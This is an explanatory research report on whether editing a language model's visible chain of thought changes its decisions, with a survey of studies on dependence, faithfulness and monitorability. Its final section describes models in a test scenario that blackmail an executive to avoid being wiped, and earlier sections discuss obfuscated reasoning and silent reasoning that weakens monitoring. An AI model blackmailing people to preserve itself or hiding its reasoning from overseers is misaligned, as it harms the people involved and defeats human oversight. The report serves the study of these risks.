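# Does editing a model's visible reasoning change its underlying decision process?

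## What visible reasoning is and what editing it could change

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before answering or acting. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, or CoT, and it can run from a few lines to tens of thousands of words. The idea dates from 2021 and 2022, when several groups found that ordinary language models solved more problems if the prompt asked them to think step by step. Since 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others have trained models to do this routinely.

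People edit visible reasoning in three ways. They change it while the model is still writing, for instance by replacing one sentence and letting the model continue. They reward or penalise it during training. They also train models on reasoning that someone has rewritten. A developer who edits the reasoning to correct the model achieves little if only the wording changes. Such an edit could also mislead overseers, who now commonly use one language model to review another's actions, reasoning or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). If it removed signs of a problem from the reasoning without changing the model's behaviour, overseers would lose the warning those signs gave them.

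A model's decision process is the whole computation that leads from prompt to answer. Part of it is written out in the visible reasoning, and the rest is in the activations, the numbers the network computes internally, which don't appear in the text.

### What an edit recomputes

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next token, the model runs the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which computes a set of activations at every token position. A mechanism called attention lets each position use the activations of earlier positions, but not later ones. The final layer's activations at the last position determine a score for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling rule picks a token using these scores, the software appends it to the text, and the process repeats. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass. In practice,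 the software caches the activations of earlier positions, so each new pass only has to compute those at the newest position.

*Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) sets out this loop formally. Later passes work from the sequence of tokens and the activations computed from it, and the characters on the screen only display those tokens. The paper thus corrects the common picture of the chain of thought as a scratchpad.

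Suppose the prompt fills positions 1 to 200, the reasoning fills positions 201 to 500, and a researcher replaces the token at position 300. Nothing changes at positions 1 to 299, because the activations there don't depend on later tokens. The model must recompute the activations from position 300 onwards. If the researcher keeps the old text after the edit, the same tokens get new activations. If the researcher discards that text and lets the model continue from the edit, the tokens themselves may also differ. The weights, the billions of numbers set by training and used in every pass, do not change.

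So whatever the model had encoded at the prompt is still there after the edit, and the final tokens can still draw on it. That includes any leaning towards a particular answer. (Such leanings do exist on some tasks: researchers can sometimes read the coming answer from activations before the model has written any reasoning.)

### Two routes to an answer

The prompt can therefore influence the answer in two ways.

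```
prompt ────► written reasoning ────► answer
   │                                   ▲
   └───────── activations alone ───────┘
```

A prompt can influence a model's answer by two routes. In the first, the prompt shapes the visible reasoning, which then shapes the answer. In the second, the positions where the model writes its answer draw directly on activations at the prompt, and the written reasoning makes no difference. Editing the reasoning interferes with the first route and leaves the second intact, so changing the text while holding the prompt fixed can show how much of the prompt's influence passes through the reasoning.

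A small example, with invented numbers, shows what the result might look like. The prompt contains two suppliers' price lists and asks which supplier is cheaper. The model adds up the prices in its reasoning, writes that Alder costs 410 and Birch costs 520, and then answers "Alder" with probability 0.90. A researcher changes 410 to 610. In one model the probability of "Alder" falls to 0.30. In another it falls to 0.85. The dependence of the answer on that piece of reasoning is the size of the drop:

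$$0.90 - 0.30 = 0.60 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.90 - 0.85 = 0.05$$

The model with the large drop was taking its answer mostly from the written total. The other model probably used another source, most likely the price list, which is still in the prompt.

That conclusion is only probable, because a small drop has a second explanation. The model might continue from the false total, detect that it does not match the price list, write a correction and answer from the corrected figure. In that case the text strongly influenced the answer, but the edit did not last. Boman argues that, in general, such a test shows sensitivity to one particular intervention and does not identify a unique cause. The paper proposes comparing several conditions on the same question: no reasoning, the model's own reasoning, a correct trace from outside, a slightly corrupted trace, and irrelevant text of the same length.

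In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) edited the intermediate text of twelve language models on tasks where a fixed rule turns that text into the answer. In one task, the model ticks items on a marking rubric for a chemistry answer and the ticked items add up to a grade, so flipping a tick changes the correct grade by a known amount. On a fact-checking task, the models' verdicts agreed with their own checklists about 72% of the time before any edit. They agreed both before and after the edit in about 49% of cases. The drop was starkest on a code-tracing task, where the largest model went from 74% to 16%. The function and its input stayed in the prompt, so the model could work out the result without the trace. On the rubric task, where a grade is hard to guess without adding up the items, the strongest models lost only 6 to 13 points.

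Agreement between text and answer is therefore poor evidence that the answer came from the text. Somov and colleagues conclude that the intermediate text acts as "influential context rather than stable causal mediators". Two things limit how far this conclusion applies to reasoning models. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning in the models that had it, so the result concerns short structured forms rather than long free-form thinking. Most of the gap also closed when an external tool applied the rule, which suggests that the models sometimes failed at the arithmetic after the edit rather than ignoring the edit.

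### Edits that reach the weights

Editing the text during one run doesn't change the model after that run ends. The other two kinds of editing work through training, which changes the model's weights.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example texts. For each example, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make every token more probable given the tokens before it, which amounts to minimising

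$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the token at step $t$ of the example. If someone has rewritten the reasoning in the examples, the model learns to write the rewritten kind.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the tokens of higher-scoring attempts more likely. The grade can cover different things. Outcome supervision scores only the final result, such as whether the sum came out right or the program passed its tests. Process supervision also scores the steps of the reasoning. One can write the total score as

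$$R = R_{\text{result}} + \lambda\, R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

with $\lambda = 0$ for pure outcome supervision. A penalty for reasoning that mentions cheating, for example, makes $\lambda$ greater than zero.

When $\lambda$ is zero, nobody grades the reasoning, but training still shapes it because some ways of reasoning lead to right answers more often than others. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare it to the activations, which training also shapes only through their contribution to the result. They think the reasoning may therefore contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intent to misbehave.

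The comparison is limited because training can adjust an activation slightly to suit the layer above it, but cannot do that to a written token. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues explain in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) that the correction signal in both SFT and RL starts at the sampled token and does not flow back through it from later passes. Training can only make whole tokens more or less likely, starting from a model that has learned to imitate human writing. They expect this to keep the text closer to ordinary language than a signal flowing back through the tokens would.

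The same weights compute the activations at the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, so training on the reasoning text can change a leaning that editing the text during a run could not. But training might instead lead the model to write more acceptable reasoning and act as before, which researchers call obfuscated reasoning.

### Three things "changing the decision" can mean

The weakest claim is that the edit changes the model's answer in that one instance. The first supplier model meets that standard, since "Alder" dropped from 0.90 to 0.30. But its decision process may not have changed at all, because it compared two totals and named the smaller one both before and after the edit, just with a different number.

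A stronger claim is that the edit changes how the model reaches its answer. Suppose the researcher deletes both totals and the model still answers "Alder", but now computes it directly from the price list. Someone who recorded only answers would report that the edit had no effect. Detecting the change requires further edits or measurements of the model's activations.

The third claim concerns the model's lasting dispositions, meaning how it will handle later prompts when nobody edits its reasoning. Only training can change these. This claim matters most for safety. It is also the hardest to test, because a model trained on new reasoning may have learned a new way of deciding, a new way of writing, or both.

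### Dependence and faithfulness

Faithfulness is researchers' term for whether a model's visible reasoning accurately describes where its answer came from. It is separate from how much the answer depends on that reasoning.

Suppose the prompt in the supplier example mentions that the user's brother runs Alder. The remark tilts the model towards Alder, and the model writes a paragraph praising Alder's delivery record before recommending it. If deleting the paragraph makes the recommendation much less likely, dependence is high, but the paragraph is still unfaithful because it never mentions the brother. Reasoning can also be faithful when dependence is low. A model may recognise the answer to an easy sum at once and then write out a correct account of how it got there, and deleting the account would not change the answer.

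The literature does not always distinguish dependence from faithfulness. Somov and colleagues call a model faithful when its decision causally depends on the intermediate text, which is what this report calls dependence. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts reasoning that works as computation with reasoning that works as rationalisation after the fact. The contrast is useful, but the paragraph about delivery records arguably does both, since it rationalises an existing leaning and also helps produce the answer. Dependence determines whether an edit to the reasoning will have an effect, while faithfulness bears on whether the editor knew what they were editing.

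### Why the text might matter, and why it might not

The best-known argument that the text matters comes from Korbak and colleagues, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. It rests on the architecture of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Within a forward pass, information moves up through the layers and across to later positions, but never down. A result that the model computes near the top can return to the bottom layers for further work only if the model writes it as a token. Because a pass has a fixed number of layers, it can do only so many steps in sequence. Any long enough chain of steps must therefore go through the text, which serves as working memory.

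In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind measure the longest chain of elementary operations a model can perform between one readable token and the next, where each operation needs the output of the one before. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculate an upper limit of 4,490 operations at one billion parameters and 11,662 at 27 billion. The limit is thus only about 2.6 times as high for a model 27 times as large. Each written token allows another pass through the model, so a reasoning trace of a thousand tokens allows a chain up to a thousand times as long.

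Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud, on problems too hard to solve in a few passes, from a propensity to do so on problems the model could solve silently. Even on hard problems, their argument shows only that some of the reasoning is in the text, and other parts, perhaps the incriminating ones, may be missing. Changing a needed step in a hard problem should therefore change the outcome, but changing a step in an easy one may or may not.

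Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, defends the rival view that reasoning is a path through internal states, and that the text sometimes reports part of this process and sometimes influences it. Wang's evidence is that the answer is often fixed in the internal states before it appears in the text, and that altering those states directly can improve reasoning without any written steps. A third possibility to rule out is that written reasoning helps because extra tokens give the model extra computational passes, whatever the tokens say. On some tasks, strings of meaningless filler preserve much of the benefit of written reasoning.

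These papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Wang accepts that the text matters in tasks that force the model to write down intermediate steps, and Korbak's group accepts that much reasoning never appears in the text. They disagree about how many of the tasks models do are hard enough to require written reasoning, and that threshold is rising. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The earlier models in those tests had reached about 6 minutes. Sheffield and colleagues record a remark by OpenAI's chief scientist that the depth of its current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Much of the gain may therefore come from models doing more with the depth they have, rather than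 from greater depth. An edit to the text that would have made an older model fail a given problem could have no effect on a newer one.

Wang also sets out a standard for showing that the text itself drives the answer. An experimenter would have to hold the amount of computation fixed and show that changing a meaningful step in the text changes the answer. The experimenter would also have to show that filler of the same length does not have the same effect as the text, and that the model's internal commitment to an answer follows the text rather than precedes it. Wang judges that most existing work falls short of this standard.

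## Cutting, corrupting and removing a model's reasoning

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning by damaging the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this in four ways, and later studies use variants of their tests. They worked with a 175-billion-parameter chat model that predates today's reasoning models and typically wrote about four sentences of reasoning before answering a multiple-choice question.

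### Four tests from 2023

In the first test, early answering, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer from what was left. Let $m(s)$ be the share of answers that stay the same when the model keeps a fraction $s$ of its reasoning. The area over that curve then summarises a whole task:

$$\text{AOC} = 1 - \int_0^1 m(s)\,ds$$

A score of 0 means that cutting never changed an answer, and higher scores mean more dependence on the text.

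For the second test, a language model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the chat model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the people do. After the edit changed 24% to 20%, the chat model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

| Task | AOC, cutting | AOC, mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
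|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
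| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The same model thus depended heavily on its reasoning for algebra (AQuA), where the full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and hardly at all for easy science, where the figure was less than 10% on all three datasets. But how much the model depended on its reasoning didn't predict very well how much the reasoning helped. LogiQA had the second-highest dependence scores, yet reasoning gained the model only about one point there, and on HellaSwag it made the model worse.

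Adding mistakes to the reasoning also changed more answers than cutting it did on all eight tasks, even on ARC Easy, where the model was right 96% of the time without any reasoning. A model may therefore follow text that it doesn't need. Some of the gap is probably due to chance, because the model rewrote the rest of its reasoning after each mistake, and rewriting can change the answer even without a mistake.

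The other two tests checked whether the text might help for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the extra computation that comes with extra tokens did not explain the benefit for this model. When another model paraphrased the reasoning without seeing the question, accuracy stayed about the same, so a code hidden in the wording did not explain the benefit either.

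*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a test that replaces the whole trace with a single "..." and counts the reasoning as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. This measures whether the answer depends on the trace, not whether the trace accurately reflects how the model reached the answer.

Lanham and colleagues then compared models of different sizes using only the simplest measure, how often the answer with reasoning differs from the answer without it. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter one. Models smaller than 13 billion parameters mostly changed theirs less often, probably because they were too weak to benefit much from reasoning. Addition problems allowed a cleaner comparison because the researchers could control the difficulty by varying the number and length of the terms.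 Larger models and easier sums both made the answer more likely to be the same with and without reasoning.

### Disturbing a reasoning model partway through

Four sentences leave little room to notice and fix a mistake, but reasoning models write far more. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested how nine open-weight reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, cope with damage to their reasoning. They used 600 problems from mathematics olympiads, 231 from science and 326 from logic, all of which every model had already solved.

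The researchers changed each model's own trace at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. They deleted everything after that point and had the same model continue eight times. A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. The experiment produced about 2.9 million continuations.

The table lists the seven changes and the length each one added. Each figure is the median over the nine models, calculated from the per-model results, and excludes the inserted text.

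| Change to the reasoning | Median change in trace length |
|---|---|
| A correct step written by another model | +6% |
| A paraphrase of everything written so far | −37% |
| A random Wikipedia paragraph | +158% |
| Random characters scattered through the last step | +18% |
| A wrong reasoning step | +16% |
| A false mathematical fact | +20% |
| The opening of an unrelated train of thought | +35% |

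Most models recovered nearly every time. In one comparison at the 30% point, the robustness score was 65% for the smallest model, 94% for an 8-billion-parameter model and 99% for QwQ-32B, one of the largest. Two of the 32-billion-parameter models stayed above 99% after five successive wrong steps, with some of their own reasoning between the steps. The smallest model's low score may not be due entirely to the disturbance, because a model that has solved a problem once may not solve it five times out of eight even when undisturbed. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote about five times as much even when the added step was correct, which means much of its extra text can't come from repairing errors.

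In mathematics, paraphrasing the reasoning did the most damage, more than wrong steps or false facts, although the researchers compared 100 paraphrases with the originals to check that the meaning had survived. In science and logic, irrelevant insertions did the most damage. Early changes generally hurt more than late ones.

Von Recum and colleagues attribute the paraphrase result to the removal of expressed doubt. In undisturbed traces, about 15% of sentences express doubt about what came before ("Wait", "let me check"). That share jumps after most of the changes and returns to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing instead lowers it to about 7%, and the models then continue in the same confident style. Seven of the nine models also write less after paraphrasing. Paraphrasing did not reduce the accuracy of Lanham's chat model, but that model's explanations were four sentences long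 and contained no extended self-checking to remove.

The explanation is plausible, though paraphrasing changes many features of a text at once. A more direct test on the logic problems partly supports the explanation. Adding the word "Wait" after an unrelated opening at the 10% point raised the robustness score by 20.5 points, while adding it after a wrong reasoning step at the same point raised the score by 0.9 points.

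### What a repaired error can mean

A recovery rate doesn't show how a model recovered from a planted error. As in the supplier example, the model may have ignored the text or read it closely and corrected it. It may also have dropped the damaged trace and solved the problem again from the prompt.

To tell these apart, a researcher needs to measure the answer at several points. Suppose the model recommends Alder even though the edited total makes Birch look cheaper. The researcher can make the model answer immediately after the false total. If the probability of "Alder" drops from 0.90 to 0.30 and climbs back only after the model has written a correction, the false total affected the answer and the correction undid the effect. If the probability stays near 0.90 throughout, the total made no difference.

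A further check is to remove the correction whenever the model writes one. If "Alder" then stays at 0.30, the written correction was doing the work. If the probability recovers anyway, the model probably corrected the error in its activations, or went back to the price list. None of this is quite clean, since interrupting a model or deleting its corrections puts it in a situation it would rarely meet by itself. (Resampling single sentences many times avoids some of that problem.)

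The published recovery rates measure only the end of the process, so they can't settle the question. The rest of von Recum and colleagues' evidence suggests that the model reads inserted text closely. After the Wikipedia paragraph, their 14-billion-parameter model wrote that the paragraph was about slavery and the Civil War, while the problem was about a two-digit number. The inserted text clearly influenced the text that followed, but that doesn't prove it influenced the answer. The paraphrase and "Wait" results come closer to proving this, because changing the style or adding one word changed how often the model answered correctly.

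When QwQ-32B took over a damaged trace from the smallest model partway through, it reached 97%. The smallest model reached only 67% when it took over from QwQ-32B, barely above the 65% it managed with its own traces. Recovery evidently depended on the model that continued the trace, and a good start by a stronger model helped very little.

### Replacing activations at the reasoning tokens

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, left the reasoning text unchanged and replaced the activations that the model computes on it. They ran a model on the same question with and without reasoning, then copied activations from the run without reasoning into the reasoning positions of the other run. If the answer depends on what the model computed at those positions, the answer's probability should fall.

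Some fall is likely whichever positions one disturbs, so the researchers did the same at an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning. They write $\Delta_{\text{cot}}$ for the fall in the answer's log-probability after patching the reasoning and $\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}$ for the fall after patching the random positions, and count any rise as zero. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, their measure of CoT-mediated influence is

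$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{cot}} - \Delta_{\text{ctrl}})}{\Delta_{\text{cot}} + \Delta_{\text{ctrl}}}$$

and they call $1 - \text{CMI}$ the bypass score. Falls of 3 and 1 give a CMI of 0.5. Falls of 2 and 2 give 0, even though patching the reasoning had a real effect, so a zero may mean only that the model was equally fragile elsewhere.

The main test used eight short items and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. Averaged over layers, both factual questions (such as "Paris is the capital of which country?") scored 0, the three arithmetic items scored 0.08, 0 and 0.13, and the three logic items scored 0.37, 0.56 and 0. But two arithmetic items and two logic items reached the maximum score of 1 in at least one group of layers.

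The pattern by task resembles Lanham's, with recall lowest and multi-step logic higher. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that reasoning is "frequently decorative", but eight items are too few to support that. Their figures are also inconsistent. The text gives a mean CMI of 0.166 and a maximum of 0.375, while the values in the table of items average 0.142 and reach 0.564.

If the log probabilities use natural logarithms, the model gave "France" a chance of about five in a million before any patching, so the measure tracked small shifts in the probability of an answer the model would almost never give. The prompts printed in the appendix, both with and without reasoning, also end with the final answer. If the experiment used them in that form, the model could have copied the answer from a line that the patching did not change.

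### When the last line gives the answer away

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) argues that many corruption studies mostly measure whether a model copies a stated answer. Worked solutions in popular mathematics benchmarks usually end with a line like "The answer is 24". A researcher who corrupts the last third of such a solution changes that line along with the reasoning, and may then conclude that the late steps matter most.

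Garcia gave models finished solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and corrupted the first, middle or last third of the steps. With Qwen 2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, corrupting the first or middle third did not lower accuracy, but corrupting the last third lowered it by 76 points. After Garcia removed only the answer line from the solutions, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 4 points.

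A second experiment varied the steps and the answer line separately. The table gives the accuracy of the 3-billion model.

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted steps | 95% | 2% |

For this model, the answer line mattered much more than the steps. The steps still had some influence, since correct steps raised accuracy from 2% to 40% when the last line was wrong.

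The larger models were less likely to repeat a wrong answer from the last line of the reasoning. When the steps before that line were correct, Qwen 2.5-7B still gave the wrong answer every time, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) did so in 30% of cases, and Qwen 2.5-32B in 1%. The 32B model got 94% of the problems right but could solve only 30% from the question alone, so it must have taken most of its answers from the steps. Yet with the answer line removed, corrupting any one third of the steps lowered its accuracy by at most 2 points. Apparently it could use the question and the remaining steps to work out what was missing. An edit to one passage can therefore have almost no effect on a model that depends heavily on the whole trace.

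Garcia's objection applies most strongly when the researcher keeps the original text that follows the edit, because the old answer line remains visible to the model. Von Recum and colleagues deleted everything after each change, so their models had to write a new conclusion. Lanham's mistakes test did the same. Lanham's early-answering test is more vulnerable to the objection. On AQuA, the model's answers rarely matched its final one until the last two sentences of the reasoning. This would happen if the model worked out the answer step by step, but also if it stated the answer in those sentences and then copied it.

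The objection also concerns how models use a finished solution. Garcia checked models while they were writing and found that fewer than 5% of answers were settled early. A model can work out a problem in its text and still rely on the last line when given a finished trace.

Even a harmless-looking edit can change a model's answers. In one version, Garcia replaced the answer line with a sentence about verifying the computation, and Qwen 2.5-7B gave answers with the sign reversed in 94 of 100 cases. For any such study, Garcia recommends recording where the traces state the answer, testing edits at every position, and checking how often the model answers correctly from the question alone.

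### Answering with no reasoning at all

That last check cuts the whole trace, so whatever the model still gets right, it can do from the prompt and its activations alone. Researchers call this its no-CoT capability. They measure it by making the model answer at once, for instance by writing the start of its answer for it, as Lanham and colleagues did with "The single, most likely answer is (". The simplest score is the share of correct answers. On GSM8K, Garcia reports 6% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and 30% for the 32-billion-parameter one.

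Raw accuracy is awkward for comparing models over time, because scores soon approach 100% on an easy test and stay near zero on a hard one. Some researchers therefore grade problems by how long a person would need to solve them, and report the longest problems a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. This is the model's no-CoT time horizon. 凤凰网 reports UK AI Security Institute (AISI) figures that put this horizon at 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and 6 minutes for earlier models. These times refer to how long a person would need, not how long the models took.

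What drives the increase? In November 2026 an OpenAI team that included its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published experiments on the question. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that no-CoT reasoning improves as the base model's perplexity falls. The base model is the network after pretraining, when it has only learned to predict text, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts:

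$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Pretraining is more or less designed to lower perplexity, so the finding implies that ordinary progress makes written reasoning less necessary. The same work links reinforcement learning and model-generated training data to CoT controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its own reasoning. Draganover (2026) reports the same strong correlation in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and wants every leading lab to publish its own figures.

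Some changes in architecture also raise no-CoT capability (what a model can do without written reasoning), according to the OpenAI team. One candidate is to run the same layers several times before writing each token, which allows more steps in sequence without any text. Draganover cites a press report that Astra works this way. However, the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* relays OpenAI's position that neither repeated layers nor direct pressure on the reasoning made Astra harder to monitor, and that the change came with general capability. The two positions are compatible, since a design can raise no-CoT capability in experiments without being the main cause in a particular product, but outsiders have little way of checking OpenAI's explanation.

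AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the maths result as part of a broader finding that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The institute still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour would require long reasoning. Dhoot's *Where does hint following and concealment arise* reports a pattern across eleven models that fits this view. The models readily followed simple hints in the prompt, but when using a hint took real computation, they had to write that computation out.

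A model that can answer a question without written reasoning may still use that reasoning when it has it. Lanham's model could answer nearly all of ARC Easy without reasoning, yet planted mistakes still changed some of its answers. A high no-CoT score means that the model has another way to reach the answer, but it doesn't prove that an edit will have no effect. A low score means that the model mostly lacks another way.

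How much a model depends on its written reasoning therefore varies with the model and the task. Once a model is good enough to benefit from reasoning, further improvement tends to make it less dependent on that reasoning for tasks of fixed difficulty, as Lanham's addition problems showed early on. AQuA's algebra questions, where that 2023 model changed its answers most often, would probably take a strong student a few minutes each. Astra can solve much harder problems than these with no written working, so the same cuts would probably change few of its answers. They might still change many of its answers on problems that would take the same student several days.

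## Replacing sentences behind a blackmail decision and a hinted answer

A model that notices a wrong sum in its reasoning can recalculate it, but deciding whether to blackmail someone involves no calculation to redo. So if the model's written reasons affect that decision, replacing one should change what it does.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a scenario adapted from Anthropic's research on blackmail by AI agents. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email for a consulting firm. It is 4:53 p.m., and emails in the inbox show that the firm will wipe Alex at 5:00, that only the new technology chief, Kyle Johnson, can stop this, and that Johnson is having an affair. The prompt also tells the model that nobody else will see its scratchpad and asks it to consider what its situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, which invites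 thoughts of survival.

A model picks each token partly at random, so any one trace is only a sample of what it might write. The researchers collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight reasoning models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the much larger Qwen3-235B, Nvidia's Llama-3.1 Nemotron Ultra and DeepSeek-R1. For each sentence, they resampled the trace 100 times, having the model write the rest again from just before that sentence. Another language model sorted the endings into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

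### Scoring a sentence

To score a sentence $S_i$, the researchers compare two sets of endings. One comes from continuations that keep $S_i$. The other comes from continuations in which the model resumed just before $S_i$ and wrote a sentence $T_i$ with a different meaning. (A small separate network measures similarity of meaning, and a similarity below the median counts as different.) The sentence's counterfactual importance is the gap between the two:

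$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \big\|\ p(A_{S_i})\,\big)$$

$A_{S_i}$ is the ending with the sentence in place and $A'_{S_i}$ the ending after resampling. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

To get a feel for the scale, suppose there are only two endings, blackmail and no blackmail, and that removing a sentence cuts the blackmail rate from 60% to 30%. The divergence is then

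$$0.3\,\ln\frac{0.3}{0.6} + 0.7\,\ln\frac{0.7}{0.4} \approx 0.18$$

A divergence of 0.002 would correspond to a fall from 60% to about 57%.

All types of sentence scored about equally important by this measure. But a model often writes the same thought again a few sentences later, so resampling once may not remove it. Macar and colleagues therefore searched each new continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the match was close enough, they resampled again from there, and repeated this until the thought was gone. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds its thought survives.

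Their stricter score, which they call counterfactual++ importance, uses only continuations in which the thought never returns:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i:\ T_j \not\approx S_i)\ \big\|\ p(A_{S_i})\,\big)$$

Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, fewer than any other type of sentence in all four models. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, equivalent to a shift of two to four percentage points in the two-ending example. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing to threaten Johnson by email, took more rounds to remove and mattered more. When the researchers inserted extra statements of self-preservation, the blackmail rate hardly changed.

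Part of the high score for planning sentences probably comes from the method. A continuation that never again mentions threatening Johnson will rarely end with an email that threatens him, so selecting such continuations is nearly the same as selecting those without blackmail. This should inflate the score of any sentence closely tied to blackmail, which makes the tiny score for self-preservation more striking.

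Self-preservation may still play a part. The prompt still announces the wipe after the sentence about survival is removed, and the model can respond to that through its activations alone. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and note that they examined only text and behaviour. The safer conclusion is that writing "my primary goal is survival" did little to cause the blackmail. An overseer who deleted such sentences would make the trace look much better but barely change the model's behaviour.

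### Handwritten, borrowed and resampled sentences

Lanham's mistakes test and many later studies insert text that somebody else wrote. Macar and colleagues call such an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the text at that point, and off-policy otherwise. They compared the two by inserting sentences that might deter a model from blackmail, such as ones that express doubt, raise an ethical concern or suggest an alternative.

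The researchers wrote some of the off-policy sentences themselves and took the rest from other models' traces and from the same model's traces in different runs. For the on-policy version, they had the model generate candidates for the next sentence and kept those with the intended meaning. They made the edits at the five most influential positions in each trace, and got similar results when they edited random positions.

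Off-policy sentences mostly had little effect on the final blackmail rate. Resampled sentences lowered it much more, in some cases to zero. The same held in a related whistleblowing scenario, where the model might expose someone's misconduct.

The immediate effects differed much less. The next table shows whether, in the 128 characters after each insertion, the model ignored the inserted sentence, acknowledged it but kept its plan, or changed its plan.

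| Scenario and response | Handwritten | From another model | Same model, other run | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: no effect | 24.5% | 26.1% | 27.6% | 11.4% |
| Blackmail: acknowledged | 10.7% | 9.7% | 10.3% | 21.1% |
| Blackmail: plan changed | 64.7% | 64.2% | 62.0% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing: no effect | 14.0% | 25.7% | 17.8% | 7.1% |
| Whistleblowing: acknowledged | 7.5% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
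| Whistleblowing: plan changed | 78.5% | 70.5% | 77.8% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, a handwritten sentence changed the plan 65% of the time and a resampled one 67%. So the models responded to handwritten sentences, but the response seldom lasted until the final decision, or it led to a plan that was no better. The latter happened in one of the paper's examples. After the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?", a model stopped thinking about Johnson's passcode and started thinking about telling others of the affair. The researchers' judge correctly counted this as a changed plan.

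A language model has no record of who wrote each sentence in its context. If a researcher inserts "But I'm not sure" where the model might have written exactly those words, every later computation is the same as if the model had written them. The advantage of resampled sentences must therefore come from what they say and how well they fit the preceding text.

The published examples support this. One handwritten sentence, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", followed a plain statement of fact about who could start the wipe. It gave the model nothing specific to doubt, and the model went on discussing the keycard. A resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", followed a far-fetched idea about Johnson's lover having the passcode. The model dropped that idea and considered writing to the board about the business risks of the shutdown instead. Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent compose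 sentences while it could see the probability the target model assigned to the words. Those edits still had less effect than resampled ones, so making a sentence probable isn't enough to match the effect of resampling.

Some of the gap may also come from selecting moments when the model's decision is still open. A model generates sentences expressing doubt more readily at those moments, and any intervention would have the most effect then.

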